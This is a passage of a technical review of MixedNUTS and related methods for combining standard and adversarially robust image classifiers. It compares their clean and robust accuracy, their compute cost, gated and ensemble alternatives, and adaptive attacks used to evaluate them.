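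Both kinds of mixture had clearly better curves than TRADES, and MixedNUTS had the best. At the same clean accuracy, a mixture of the two extreme networks was more robust than a single network trained for a compromise. TRADES also requires training another network for each point on its curve, while MixedNUTS requires only a search of a few seconds.

This experiment is a fairer test of mixing than the headline results because the two mixed networks have the same architecture and neither used a large pretraining set. It is also small. The TRADES curve has no point between 0.3 and 6, a range that includes many of the compromises a user might want, and the networks are much weaker than those in the headline results.

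A mixture has twice as many weights as either of the two networks it combines, and this alone could explain an advantage over a single network. To test this, Bai and colleagues trained a larger TRADES network with the same number of weights as the mixture, the same amount of computation per image and a similar capacity for parallel processing. The larger network had no better clean or robust accuracy than the original.

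However, they kept all the other training settings unchanged, and they suggest that the training schedule was unsuitable for the larger network. The control shows that doubling a network's size does not automatically improve it, but not how a well-trained network of that size would compare. In the scaling experiments of Bartoldson and colleagues, larger networks needed more training images to perform at their best, and the larger TRADES network was trained without additional images.

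### The standard networks' extra data

The headline results compare classifiers trained on different data. The robust CIFAR networks used the original training pictures and 50 million images generated from them, while the ResNet-152s were pretrained on a large collection of real photographs. For ImageNet, the weights that Bai and colleagues link to are for a ConvNeXt V2-L trained on ImageNet-21k, the 22,000-class version of the dataset, with about 13 million images. Part of the gap between the two networks therefore reflects additional information about images rather than accuracy lost by making a network robust.

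The choice of standard classifier matters most on CIFAR-100. Hou and Liu's standard WideResNet-28-10, trained without extra data, reached 78.38% clean accuracy there, compared with 91.38% for the pretrained ResNet-152. If mixing in Hou and Liu's network instead still closed 49% of the clean-accuracy gap between the robust and standard classifiers, clean accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points rather than 7.9. On CIFAR-10, where their network reached 95.37%, the gain would be about 0.8 points rather than 1.9. These are rough estimates, since the percentage might change with a different network, and a standard network trained on the generated images would probably be more accurate than theirs.

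Users of the mixture still get the gain, even if it comes partly from extra data. Strong pretrained networks are freely available, and mixing can use them without repeating the pretraining adversarially, which would take a lot of compute. Bai and colleagues describe their ImageNet mixture as the first robust model to use a pretraining set as large as ImageNet-21k.

A fairer comparison would be with a single network trained adversarially on the same extra data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained such a network, the large vision transformer ViT-H/14, on ImageNet and ImageNet-21k. It reached 79.0% clean accuracy, 2.5 points below the mixture, and 60.5% robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD. The mixture's 58.50% robust accuracy was measured against AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack, so the two robust figures aren't directly comparable.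 The clean accuracies suggest that mixing makes better use of the extra images than adversarial training does, although the architectures also differed.

### The cost of running two networks

Both networks must process every image, so the mixture's cost is the sum of theirs. Averaging the outputs takes almost no computation. Bai and colleagues measure the cost in GFLOPs, or billions of arithmetic operations per image:

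| Dataset | Weights, robust network | Weights, mixture | GFLOPs, robust network | GFLOPs, mixture | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 267 million | 500 million | 121.0 | 151.0 | 25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 267 million | 500 million | 77.6 | 107.6 | 39% |
| ImageNet | 198 million | 395 million | 68.1 | 136.9 | 101% |

The 25% increase in computation that the paper highlights on CIFAR-10 is low because the robust network there already needs an unusually large amount. The ResNet-152 adds the same 30 GFLOPs on both CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet, the two networks need about the same amount of computation, so mixing them doubles it. Memory use for the weights nearly doubles on all three datasets. Running the two networks at the same time on separate processors limits the delay but doesn't reduce the total computation.

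### Current positions on RobustBench

As of April 2026, MixedNUTS ranks sixth on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table and third on the CIFAR-100 table. It ranks fourth on the ImageNet table that Croce and colleagues distribute with the RobustBench software.

| Dataset | Rank | Clean accuracy of MixedNUTS | Clean accuracy of higher-ranked models | Robust accuracy of MixedNUTS | Robust accuracy of the leader |
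|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6th | 95.19% | 93.11% to 93.68% | 69.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3rd | 83.08% | 75.13% to 75.22% | 41.80% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4th | 81.48% | 78.62% to 78.92% | 58.50% | 59.68% |

The leaderboard ranks models by robust accuracy alone, so the clean accuracy a mixture recovers does not improve its rank. Mixing slightly reduces robustness, so each mixture ranks below its own robust component, which is fourth on CIFAR-10, first on CIFAR-100 and second on ImageNet. Every model above MixedNUTS has lower clean accuracy, by at least 1.5 points on CIFAR-10, 7.9 on CIFAR-100 and 2.6 on ImageNet. Small differences in rank mean little; for example, the fifth model on ImageNet is only 0.02 points less robust than MixedNUTS, a difference of one image out of 5,000.

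The top model on CIFAR-10 is the WideResNet-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million generated images. Its robust accuracy is 4 points higher than the mixture's, and its clean accuracy is 1.5 points lower. Nobody has submitted a mixture that contains this network. The only mixtures of a standard and a robust network on the leaderboard come from Bai and various co-authors, and the robust networks in them date from 2023 or earlier.

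### Newer single networks that match or beat the mixtures

Some robust networks not in these tables now have higher clean accuracy as well. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports results for vision transformers trained with TRADES and 50 million generated images. The ImageNet network below has about a billion weights and is the largest that Wang and colleagues trained. All robust accuracies were measured with AutoAttack.

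| Dataset | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/2, 85 million weights | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/2, 302 million weights | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-L/2, 302 million weights | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet | MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| ImageNet | ViT-g/14, 1,013 million weights | 83.9% | 71.0% |

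On CIFAR-10, the larger transformer has higher clean accuracy and robustness than the mixture, with about 60% as many weights and no real photographs beyond the original training set. The smaller transformer nearly matches the mixture's clean accuracy and is 2.8 points more robust. It needs a little over half the computation of a WideResNet-70-16, while the mixture needs almost twice that network's computation. On CIFAR-100, the mixture leads by 0.6 points in clean accuracy but is 2.3 points less robust.

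These results took much more training. Wu and colleagues trained the larger CIFAR-10 network for 10,000 epochs at 3.18 updates per second on a cluster of Google's TPU processors, which comes to about 43 hours at 50,000 images per epoch. They acknowledge that the computation required may put their method out of reach of researchers with fewer resources. The ImageNet network was trained on about 1.3 billion captioned web images. Training it took about 12 times as much computation as training the robust Swin-L in the mixture, even though Wang and colleagues reduced the computation by using small images and weak attacks for most of the training. Tuning MixedNUTS takes far less computation, but it requires an already trained robust network.

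Mixing could in principle improve the newer networks too, but their clean accuracy is already closer to that of standard networks, so they have less to gain. Suppose that mixing with the same standard networks closed the same share of the clean-accuracy gap as before, and again reduced robust accuracy by about 2% of its value. The larger CIFAR-10 transformer would then gain about 1.0 point of clean accuracy and lose 1.4 points of robust accuracy, and the ImageNet network would gain 0.8 and lose 1.3. The gain would clearly exceed the loss only on CIFAR-100, where the standard network is still 8.9 points more accurate on clean images. Mixing there would add 4.3 points of clean accuracy and remove 0.9 points of robust accuracy. The actual figures would depend on the new networks' confidence margins and on how much standard networks have also improved.

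## Other combinations: trained gates, distillation and merged weights

MixedNUTS gives the robust network the same weight on every image and requires no training. Other methods train an extra part, retrain the networks themselves, or need networks of the same design. Training could in principle do better than a fixed formula because it can adapt the combination to each image.

### A mixing weight for each image

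In adaptive smoothing, Bai and colleagues replace the fixed mixing weight α with a weight α(x) that a third network, the gate, computes from the image. The best weight varies between images because the standard network is more reliable on unmodified images, while the robust one is more reliable on images perturbed to fool the standard one. On CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues attacked mixtures of two ResNet-18s with many different weights, then ran each network alone on the resulting images. The robust network was more accurate when the attacked mixture had a weight below 0.9967. Above that, the standard network was more accurate, because a perturbation aimed almost entirely at the robust network often doesn't fool the standard one.

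Bai and colleagues proved that an ideal gate exists if no perturbed image could have come from two original images with different labels. This gate sets α to 0 wherever the standard network is right and to 1 everywhere else, so the mixture is right whenever either network is right. The mixture therefore has at least the clean accuracy of the standard network and at least the robust accuracy of the robust one.

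This definition uses the correct answer, so it doesn't help anyone find the gate. With only two classes, the ideal gate would make the robust network unnecessary, because a user could take the standard network's answer when α is 0 and the other class when α is 1, and always be right. Finding the ideal gate is then as hard as finding a perfect robust classifier. Like the theorem of Yang and colleagues on separated classes, the result shows that a solution exists but not that a network can learn it.

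### Building and training the gate

The gate is a modified ResNet-18 that takes in features from an early layer and a middle layer of each classifier. The classifiers' weights stay fixed. Because the gate relies on these features, a user who replaces either classifier has to retrain it, whereas MixedNUTS accepts a new standard network without any change.

Training the gate only on the cross-entropy of the whole mixture, on clean and attacked pictures, works poorly. Robust networks resist attacks much better on their training pictures than on new ones, so the training set contains few pictures on which the robust network fails and the gate should favour the standard one. Bai and colleagues added a second loss that treats the gate's decision as a binary choice between the networks, with the correct choice determined by whether and how the picture was attacked. The best version used this second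 loss plus a small multiple of the product of the two losses. The product penalises the gate's errors more on pictures that the mixture gets wrong.

At test time, they restrict the gate to a narrow range of weights, from 0.96 to 1 in their main CIFAR-10 model and from 0.84 to 0.99 or 0.815 to 0.915 in two CIFAR-100 models. The margin lemma still applies with the lowest weight in the range, so even an attacker who fully controls the CIFAR-10 gate cannot overturn the robust network's answer if its margin stays above 0.042. For the CIFAR-100 models, the thresholds are 0.19 and 0.23.

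To measure what the gate adds, Bai and colleagues adjusted CIFAR-10 mixtures to 90% clean accuracy and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. Robust accuracy was 52.6% with a fixed weight and 55.7% with the best gate. This gain of about three points may not hold against AutoAttack, which lowers the accuracy of gated mixtures much further than PGD does.

### Four attacks on the gate

The gate gives an attacker a new target, since lowering α hands control to the vulnerable standard network. Bai and colleagues tested four attacks:

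- **A:** 20 steps of PGD using the gradients of both classifiers but not the gate's.
- **B:** the same attack with the gate's gradient included.
- **C:** AutoAttack on the whole system.
- **D:** AutoAttack with an added Auto-PGD loss term that drives α down.

They trained separate gates on pictures from attacks A, B and C. For C, they used only the two Auto-PGD components. They also varied the attack's strength at random and often rewarded it for lowering α, so the training data included attacks on the gate itself.

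| Dataset | Gate trained on | Clean | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A | 92.05% | 57.22% | 56.63% | 40.04% | 39.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | B | 92.07% | 57.25% | 57.09% | 40.02% | 39.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | C | 91.51% | 56.30% | 56.29% | 42.78% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | A | 83.99% | 40.04% | 30.59% | 23.54% | 23.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | B | 83.96% | 39.80% | 34.48% | 26.37% | 26.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | C | 80.90% | 39.26% | 38.92% | 32.94% | 32.80% |

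The gates mainly resist the attacks they were trained on. The CIFAR-100 gate trained on attack A keeps 40.04% accuracy against that attack. Its accuracy falls to 30.59% when the attacker can use the gate's gradient, and to 23.54% against AutoAttack. Training on AutoAttack perturbations recovers about nine of the lost percentage points.

Attacks designed to lower α reduced accuracy barely more than ordinary AutoAttack did, and in one case accuracy was slightly higher. The gates may resist this tactic because they were trained against it, but a differently designed attack might lower α more effectively.

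The robust CIFAR-10 network in these tests alone has 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.09% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the gate trained on C, the mixture gains 6.6 points of clean accuracy and loses 10.4 points of robust accuracy. The trade-off is much better on CIFAR-100, where the robust network alone has 69.17% clean accuracy and 36.98% under AutoAttack, and the mixture gains 11.7 points and loses 4.2.

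### Comparison with MixedNUTS

Bai and colleagues obtained their main results with stronger networks. The table sets them beside those of MixedNUTS, using AutoAttack for robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Method | Robust network alone, clean / robust | Mixture, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive smoothing | 93.25% / 70.69% | 95.23% / 68.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS | 93.27% / 71.07% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
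| CIFAR-100 | Adaptive smoothing | 75.22% / 42.67% | 85.21% / 38.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 75.22% / 42.67% | 83.08% / 41.80% |

On CIFAR-10, adaptive smoothing and MixedNUTS gain about the same clean accuracy, but adaptive smoothing loses 2.6 points of robust accuracy and MixedNUTS loses 1.4. On CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing has 2.1 points more clean accuracy than MixedNUTS and 3.1 points less robust accuracy. With a looser setting, tuned on 100 images, MixedNUTS reached 85.1% clean and 39.5% robust accuracy on a sample of 1,000 CIFAR-100 images. That is about as good as adaptive smoothing with its trained gate, so these results show no clear benefit from training a gate.

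Bai and colleagues report that *OODRobustBench* (2023), a benchmark for robustness under changed conditions, found adaptive smoothing more robust to attack types unseen in training than all the other models tested, including its own robust network. They give no accuracies. The finding is surprising because the gate did much worse against attacks missing from its training, and it would be more convincing if the unseen attacks had also targeted the gate.

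### Why a gate is an attack detector

A gate that uses the standard network for clean images and the robust one for attacked images has to detect adversarial images, and such detectors have a poor record. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers and bypassed all of them. Against an attacker who knew the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

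To fool a classifier and its detector together, Carlini and Wagner treated them as one classifier with an extra class, "adversarial". If the detector outputs D, which is positive for pictures it considers adversarial, the score of the extra class is

$$(D+1)\times\max_i z_i$$

where the zᵢ are the classifier's logits. Suppose the highest logit is 10. If D is 0.2, the extra class scores 12 and wins, so the detector has caught the picture. If D is −0.2, it scores 8 and the ordinary prediction stands. An attacker can then use a standard attack to push the picture towards any ordinary class, which also gets it past the detector.

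Adaptive smoothing's gate is based on one of the ten detectors, which uses a classifier's internal layers. That detector caught 99% of pictures from simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against a stronger attack that didn't target the detector, it caught 81% and falsely flagged 28% of clean pictures. The combined attack defeated it completely. This required perturbations that were 34% larger on average, but the pictures still looked the same as the originals.

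In response to this history, Bai and colleagues feed features from two classifiers into the gate and train it on attacks that target it. Their method also depends less on detection than a pure detector does, since a mixture with a fixed weight already works fairly well. Their results still fit the pattern that a detector recognises the attacks it was trained on.

### Detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

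A result in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) may explain these failures. The paper considers classifiers that can reject an image instead of labelling it. Such a classifier counts as robust on an image if it labels the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version perturbed by up to ε. Tramèr proved that any such classifier can be turned into an ordinary one, which never rejects, with at least the same robust accuracy against perturbations of up to ε/2.

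With a detector that is robust at 8/255, the new classifier can correctly label a picture that an attacker has changed by up to 4/255. It first runs the detector and uses its label if there is one. If the detector rejects the picture, the classifier searches all pictures within 4/255 of it for one that the detector accepts, and gives that picture's label. The search always succeeds because the original picture is in this range and the detector accepts it. The label is correct because every picture in the range is within 8/255 of the original, where the detector never gives a wrong label. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

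The search is far too slow to run on a deep network, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical classifier. However, the construction needs no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation. Tramèr therefore uses the theorem to check whether published claims are plausible. For 12 of 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One CIFAR-10 detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% at an l2 budget of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best known figure was 30%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that didn't target them.

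Certified results agree closely with the theorem. They are proofs, so they cannot overstate robustness. The best certified CIFAR-10 classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

The same check applies to the ideal gate. Suppose it controls the standard CIFAR-10 network with 98.50% clean accuracy, and a user rejects every picture on which it would choose the robust network. The user would never accept a wrong label, so the construction would give a classifier with 98.50% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best robust accuracy without external data was about 79% when Tramèr wrote. A gate that recognises only some attacks is consistent with the theorem, but a nearly perfect one would be a breakthrough in robust classification.

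Limits on classifiers also carry over to detectors. The trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved for their artificial data holds for any detector facing an attacker with twice the budget. The paper's text has half the budget, but its proof gives twice the budget.

### Mixtures of experts

Adaptive smoothing is a mixture of experts, a design in which a router sets the weight given to each of several networks. Two later designs train the experts as well as the router.

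Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, combine a standard model and a robust model with a fixed weight α. Each model is a mixture of four ResNet-18 experts, with a router that picks one expert for each image. An attack can make the router switch to a weaker expert, so they add a term to adversarial training that keeps the second-ranked expert's output stable under perturbation. They then train the two models together, alternating between the robust model's loss on attacked images and the combination's loss on clean ones.

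At α = 0.7 on CIFAR-10, joint training raised clean accuracy from 89.81% to 92.29% and accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack from 67.81% to 74.62%. The AutoAttack figures are much lower, and they depend on which part the attack targets:

| Combination | Attack on the whole | Attack on the robust half | Attack on the standard half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves trained separately | 33.64% | 34.20% | 14.34% |
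| Halves trained together | 54.55% | 51.13% | 45.55% |

The paper's headline AutoAttack result is 54.55%, but all three attacks have the same budget, so the true robust accuracy can be no higher than 45.55%. An attack on the whole system should be at least as effective as one on half of it. When it is weaker, its gradients are probably misleading, perhaps because the routers' choice of a single expert has no derivative. Zhang and colleagues also tried a smooth substitute for the router on a single standard mixture. This lowered accuracy under PGD only from 52.54% to 46.02%, while an attack aimed at the experts lowered it to 3.11%. Joint training clearly helps against the attacks tested, but these figures don't show how robust the resulting system is.

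*Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2025) first trains nine ResNet-18s separately: one on clean images, four on single-step attacks and four on PGD attacks. It then trains all nine together with a gate that weights each network's output. On CIFAR-10, the system has 91.19% clean accuracy and 64.2% accuracy against 100-step PGD with three restarts.

The attack in this test appears far too weak. It left an ordinary ResNet-18 with 37.07% accuracy and an undefended DenseNet-169 with 45.72%. With the same budget, Bai and colleagues' 20-step PGD attack left a standard ResNet-18 with 0.10%. Meymani and Razavi-Far argue that their defence doesn't mask gradients because its accuracy falls steadily as attacks get stronger. That is weak evidence when the attack fails on more than a third of the pictures even on an undefended network, and they report no AutoAttack results. Training took about 240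 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100s, and every image must pass through nine networks.

### Averaging robust networks trained at a smaller budget

Ensembles can also improve the trade-off without a standard network. In *Revisiting Ensembles in an Adversarial Context*, Saligrama and Leclerc (2020) used the fact that a network trained at a smaller budget has higher clean accuracy. They adversarially trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points and averaged their outputs. The robust accuracies below are for an l2 budget of 0.5.

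| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One network trained at 0.5 | 88.30% | 68.73% |
| One network trained at 0.22 | 92.86% | 59.47% |
| Eight networks trained at 0.22 | 93.95% | 68.79% |
| Eight networks trained at 0.5 | 89.36% | 73.08% |

Eight networks trained at 0.22 match the robustness of one trained at 0.5 and have 5.7 points more clean accuracy. Most of the improvement comes from the first four to eight networks.

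Part of the explanation is that the loss is a convex function of a network's output, so the loss of the networks' average output is never higher than the average of their losses. The attacker must also use one perturbation against all the networks, whereas attacks on separate networks can use a different one for each. The ensemble's worst-case loss is therefore no higher than the average worst-case loss of its members. This bound on the loss doesn't predict a nine-point rise in robust accuracy.

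Saligrama and Leclerc also joined a strongly robust network, trained at 0.4, to a nearly standard one, trained at 0.05. They fed the features of both into a new final layer and adversarially trained only that layer. The combined network had 91.36% clean and 67.95% robust accuracy. Averaging two such pairs, with 90% of the weight on one, gave 91.61% and 69.99%. This needs less computation at test time than eight networks, but each pair needs its own trained final layer.

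These figures are the best of five runs, which inflates the results in every row, and they don't include an AutoAttack test. The method also multiplies the compute needed to classify an image by the number of networks. A mixture of one standard and one robust network needs only two.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of existing networks, its teachers. Bai and colleagues mention a method from 2023 that uses one standard network and one robust network as teachers. They call its results impressive but say its training is time-consuming.

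The student replaces both teachers at test time, so a student of similar size needs about half as much computation as a mixture of the two. But the balance between clean and robust accuracy is fixed once training ends. The margin lemma also gives no guarantee for the student, which only approximates its teachers. Raghunathan and colleagues studied robust self-training, a related method that uses only a standard teacher.

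### Merged weights

Another way to avoid running several networks is to average their weights instead of their outputs. The merged network is no larger than one of the originals. The originals must have the same architecture, which rules out the pairs of networks in the main MixedNUTS results. Even networks with the same architecture can't always be merged successfully.

Averaging two networks' weights can give a different result from averaging their outputs, even when both networks compute the same function. For example, a network with one input x and two hidden units can compute max(x, 0) in the first unit and max(−x, 0) in the second, then subtract the second from the first to output x. A second network with the same units in the opposite order also outputs x. Averaging the two outputs gives x again, but averaging the weights gives each hidden unit an input weight of 0, the average of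 1 and −1, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

Networks trained from different random starting points usually arrange their units differently, so merging their weights tends to fail. Merging works much better for copies of one trained network that have each been trained further, and the result is called a model soup. Adding the difference between a robust and a standard network's weights to a third network also requires the networks' units to match. The margin lemma doesn't cover merged networks either, because it applies only to averaged outputs.

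Averaging weights from different points in a single training run avoids the problem of mismatched units. Bai and colleagues compared a training method that combines this averaging with distillation and self-training against a fixed-weight mixture of two TRADES networks on CIFAR-10, and found similar trade-offs. They also tested instance-adaptive adversarial training, which varies the training budget from picture to picture and reached 89.19% clean accuracy and 53.73% accuracy under PGD. The mixture could match both accuracies, and changing only its mixing weight could also move it to about 92.5% clean accuracy and 50% under PGD.

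## Adaptive attacks on mixtures of a standard and a robust classifier

An attacker can fool a mixture without fooling its robust network. If the true class is y, the attacker needs a perturbation δ within the budget and a wrong class j for which

$$(1-\alpha)\bigl[g_j(x+\delta)-g_y(x+\delta)\bigr]+\alpha\bigl[h_j(x+\delta)-h_y(x+\delta)\bigr]>0$$

The first bracket is the standard network's preference for the wrong class, and the second is the robust network's. In MixedNUTS, the standard network's output is one-hot, so the first bracket equals 1 as soon as that network answers j. The attack then succeeds if

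$$\tilde h_y(x+\delta)-\tilde h_j(x+\delta)<\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

where h̃ again stands for the transformed robust probabilities. The robust network may still prefer the true class, as long as its lead over j is below the margin threshold.

The standard network is easy to fool on its own, and reducing the robust network's margin for the correct class is easier than reversing it. But one perturbation has to do both. Each pixel value can move in only one direction, and fooling the two networks may require opposite changes. Bai and colleagues found with their two ResNet-18s that a perturbation aimed at the robust network often leaves the standard network's prediction unchanged.

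### Two ways to get below the threshold

Suppose a mixture with the published MixedNUTS settings and a threshold of 0.014 classifies a CIFAR-100 picture of a fox. An attack lowers the robust network's normalised logit for "fox" to 3.3, with "wolf" second at 2.5. The robust network still predicts "fox", but after the transformation "fox" has a probability of 1.90% and every other class about 0.99%, so the lead is only 0.009, which is below the threshold. If the same perturbation makes the standard network predict "wolf", the mixture gives "wolf" a score of 0.0238 and "fox" 0.0187, and misclassifies the picture. Any other wrong prediction from the standard network would also win. If the "fox" logit were 3.6, the lead would be 0.049 and the standard network could not overturn it.

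The attacker could instead raise the logit of one rival class until it almost ties with that of the true class. When both logits are high, this is almost as hard as making the robust network misclassify the image. If the logit for "fox" is 6.1, the logit for "wolf" has to come within about 0.0004 of it, because the transformation magnifies the gap. Mixing therefore adds a weakness mainly on images where an attack can push the robust network's top logit down to about 3.4 without changing its prediction.

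### Attacks on one network at a time

Before MixedNUTS, Bai and colleagues tested plain mixtures with three versions of 20-step PGD, which used the gradient of the standard network, the robust network, and the whole mixture, respectively. As the mixing weight rose, accuracy rose under the attack using the standard network's gradient and fell under the one using the robust network's. At weights above 0.55, the attack using the mixture's gradient was more effective than either.

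Bai and colleagues take this as evidence that the plain mixture doesn't mask its gradients. If it did, perturbations made on one of its networks would probably fool it more often than those made with its own gradient. The argument is reasonable, but it relies only on total accuracies. Counting an image as robust only if it withstands all three attacks would be a stricter test, because some images may withstand the attack on the whole mixture but fail under an attack on one network. The result also doesn't carry over to MixedNUTS, which adds steps that interfere with gradients.

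### Where the gradients of MixedNUTS vanish

The standard network's one-hot output is the more obvious obstacle. A small change to the image usually leaves this output unchanged, so its gradient is zero. An attacker who follows the mixture's gradient therefore learns nothing about how to fool the standard network.

GELU causes a similar problem in the robust half, because it is nearly flat for low logits. With the CIFAR-100 settings, a transformed logit changes about 75 times as fast as the normalised logit when the normalised logit is 6.1, but less than a hundred-millionth as fast, and in the opposite direction, when it is −1. An attacker following the gradient therefore gets almost no guidance on how to raise a class that starts far behind.

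High logits can also cause problems. Normalised logits of 8.0 and 3.0 become 337 and 0.16 after the transformation. Softmax gives the second class a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴⁶, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 0. If the standard network also answers correctly, the cross-entropy loss and its gradient are both exactly 0.

### A substitute mixture and a gradient bypass

Bai and colleagues designed two adaptive versions of AutoAttack to get around these obstacles. Both use a smooth substitute for the mixture:

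$$\hat f_i(x)=\log\bigl((1-\alpha_d)\,g_i(x)+0.9\,\alpha_d\,h_i(x)+0.1\,\alpha_d\,\tilde h_i(x)\bigr)$$

Here g is the standard network's ordinary probabilities, which have a usable gradient and the same top class as the one-hot output. Nine tenths of the robust network's share goes to its ordinary probabilities, which bypass the transformation, and one tenth goes to the transformed probabilities, so the attack still accounts for the transformation. The weight α_d comes from the usual search without the nonlinear steps.

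In the first version, the three gradient attacks in AutoAttack compute their loss and its gradient on the substitute. The resulting perturbations count as successful only if they fool the real mixture. Square Attack runs directly on the real mixture.

The second version is a straight-through bypass, a technique that researchers also use to train networks containing steps without a derivative. It gives the attacker a single function:

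$$\hat f(x)+\mathrm{stop}\bigl(f(x)-\hat f(x)\bigr)$$

The stop operation passes on the value of the bracket but treats it as a constant when the program computes gradients. If the substitute's output for a class is 2.0 and the real mixture's is 3.5, the function returns 2.0 + 1.5 = 3.5. Its gradient is the substitute's, because the 1.5 counts as a constant. The attacker gets the real outputs and a usable gradient, and the original AutoAttack code runs without changes, so Bai and colleagues used this version for their RobustBench submission.

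| Dataset | Robust accuracy, substitute | Robust accuracy, bypass | Difference in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.71% | 70.08% | 37 of 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.80% | 41.91% | 11 of 10,000 |
| ImageNet | 58.50% | 58.62% | 6 of 5,000 |

The substitute attack is slightly stronger on all three datasets, and Bai and colleagues report its figures as their main results. The bypass may be weaker because it computes the loss from the real outputs. When the mixture assigns the true class a probability of 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to those outputs is zero, and so is its product with the substitute's gradient.

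Close agreement between the two attacks is only mild evidence that both are near the worst case, since they use the same substitute and could miss the same adversarial examples. Each attack may also succeed on some images where the other fails. Counting only the images that withstand both would give a robust accuracy no higher than the substitute attack's.

### A check for gradient masking

Bai and colleagues also ran the substitute attack on CIFAR-100 without the partial bypass, so that all of the robust network's gradient passed through the transformation. Measured robust accuracy rose from 41.80% to 42.97%, and Square Attack found 12 vulnerable images that the gradient attacks had missed, compared with none when the partial bypass was used.

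Since a black-box attack beat the gradient attacks on these 12 images, the transformation must have masked the gradient. The accuracy alone could have raised suspicion, because at 42.97% the mixture would have seemed more robust than its own robust network, which has 42.67%. A mixture can be more robust than its robust network, because the standard network sometimes outvotes the robust network when an attack has only narrowly fooled the robust network. But this is unlikely when the standard network is so easy to fool.

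Square Attack found only a small part of what the weaker attack had missed. The gap of 1.17 points corresponds to 117 images. If the 42.97% already excludes the 12 images Square Attack found, as AutoAttack's final figure normally would, then the gradient attacks missed at least 129 vulnerable images, and Square Attack found about one in eleven of them. Those 12 images are 0.12% of the test set, below the 0.2-point threshold for Croce and colleagues' warning. The automatic check would therefore not have flagged an evaluation that was wrong by more than a point.

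By the same arithmetic, Square Attack could have found nothing in the final test even if the substitute attack had missed some images. If Square Attack again found one in eleven of the missed images, it would have about a one in seven chance of finding none when there were 20, but less than a 1% chance when there were 50. On that assumption, the substitute attack probably misses no more than a few tenths of a percentage point of the images. But the images it misses may be harder for Square Attack too. The test also doesn't cover the one-hot output, since both runs used the standard network's ordinary probabilities for the gradient.

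### Upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy

The margin lemma limits how far any attack on a mixture can go. Write τ for the margin threshold, and let m be the smallest lead that an attacker can leave the true class in the robust network's probabilities:

$$m=\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \min_{i\ne y}\ \bigl[h_y(x+\delta)-h_i(x+\delta)\bigr]$$

If m is negative, an attacker can make the robust network give a wrong class a higher probability than the correct one. For MixedNUTS, this formula uses the transformed probabilities.

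If m is at least τ, the lemma guarantees that the mixture is right under every perturbation. If m is below −τ, some perturbation gives a wrong class i a lead of more than τ. Even if the standard network is certain of the true class, the mixture's score for i minus its score for y is then more than

$$-(1-\alpha)+\alpha\cdot\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}=0$$

so the mixture is wrong. Together, these two cases give

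$$\Pr[m\ge\tau]\ \le\ \text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ 1-\Pr[m<-\tau]$$

The standard network can affect the result only on images with m between −τ and τ. For a weight of 0.8, where τ is 0.25, the cases are:

| Smallest lead m | Robust network alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Right | Right, whatever the standard network's output |
| 0.10 | Right | Wrong if the same perturbation misleads the standard network enough |
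| −0.10 | Wrong | Right only if the standard network supports the true class strongly enough |
| −0.30 | Wrong | Wrong, whatever the standard network's output |

The robust network's own robust accuracy is the share of images with a positive m, so it lies between the same bounds. A mixture can therefore, in principle, be slightly more robust than its robust network. But a standard network with 0% robust accuracy gives little protection, so the mixture's true robust accuracy is probably near the lower bound.

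The upper bound is useful when a mixture's gradients may be unreliable. An evaluator can attack the robust network alone and count the images on which some wrong class leads by more than τ. The mixture provably fails on every such image, and the calculation does not use the one-hot output.

The lower bound is harder to establish, because attacks can only overestimate m. But it rules out a sudden collapse as long as the robust network keeps large margins. Other ensembles lack this protection. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues reduced one such ensemble's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. To cause a comparable fall in MixedNUTS, an attack would have to lower the robust network's margins on most of the images that now count as robust.

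### Comparison with the tuning target

The MixedNUTS search chose its settings so that a share β of the margins under attack reach the threshold. Multiplying β by the robust network's accuracy therefore gives an estimate of the lower bound:

| Dataset | β | β × robust network's accuracy | Measured robust accuracy of the mixture | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
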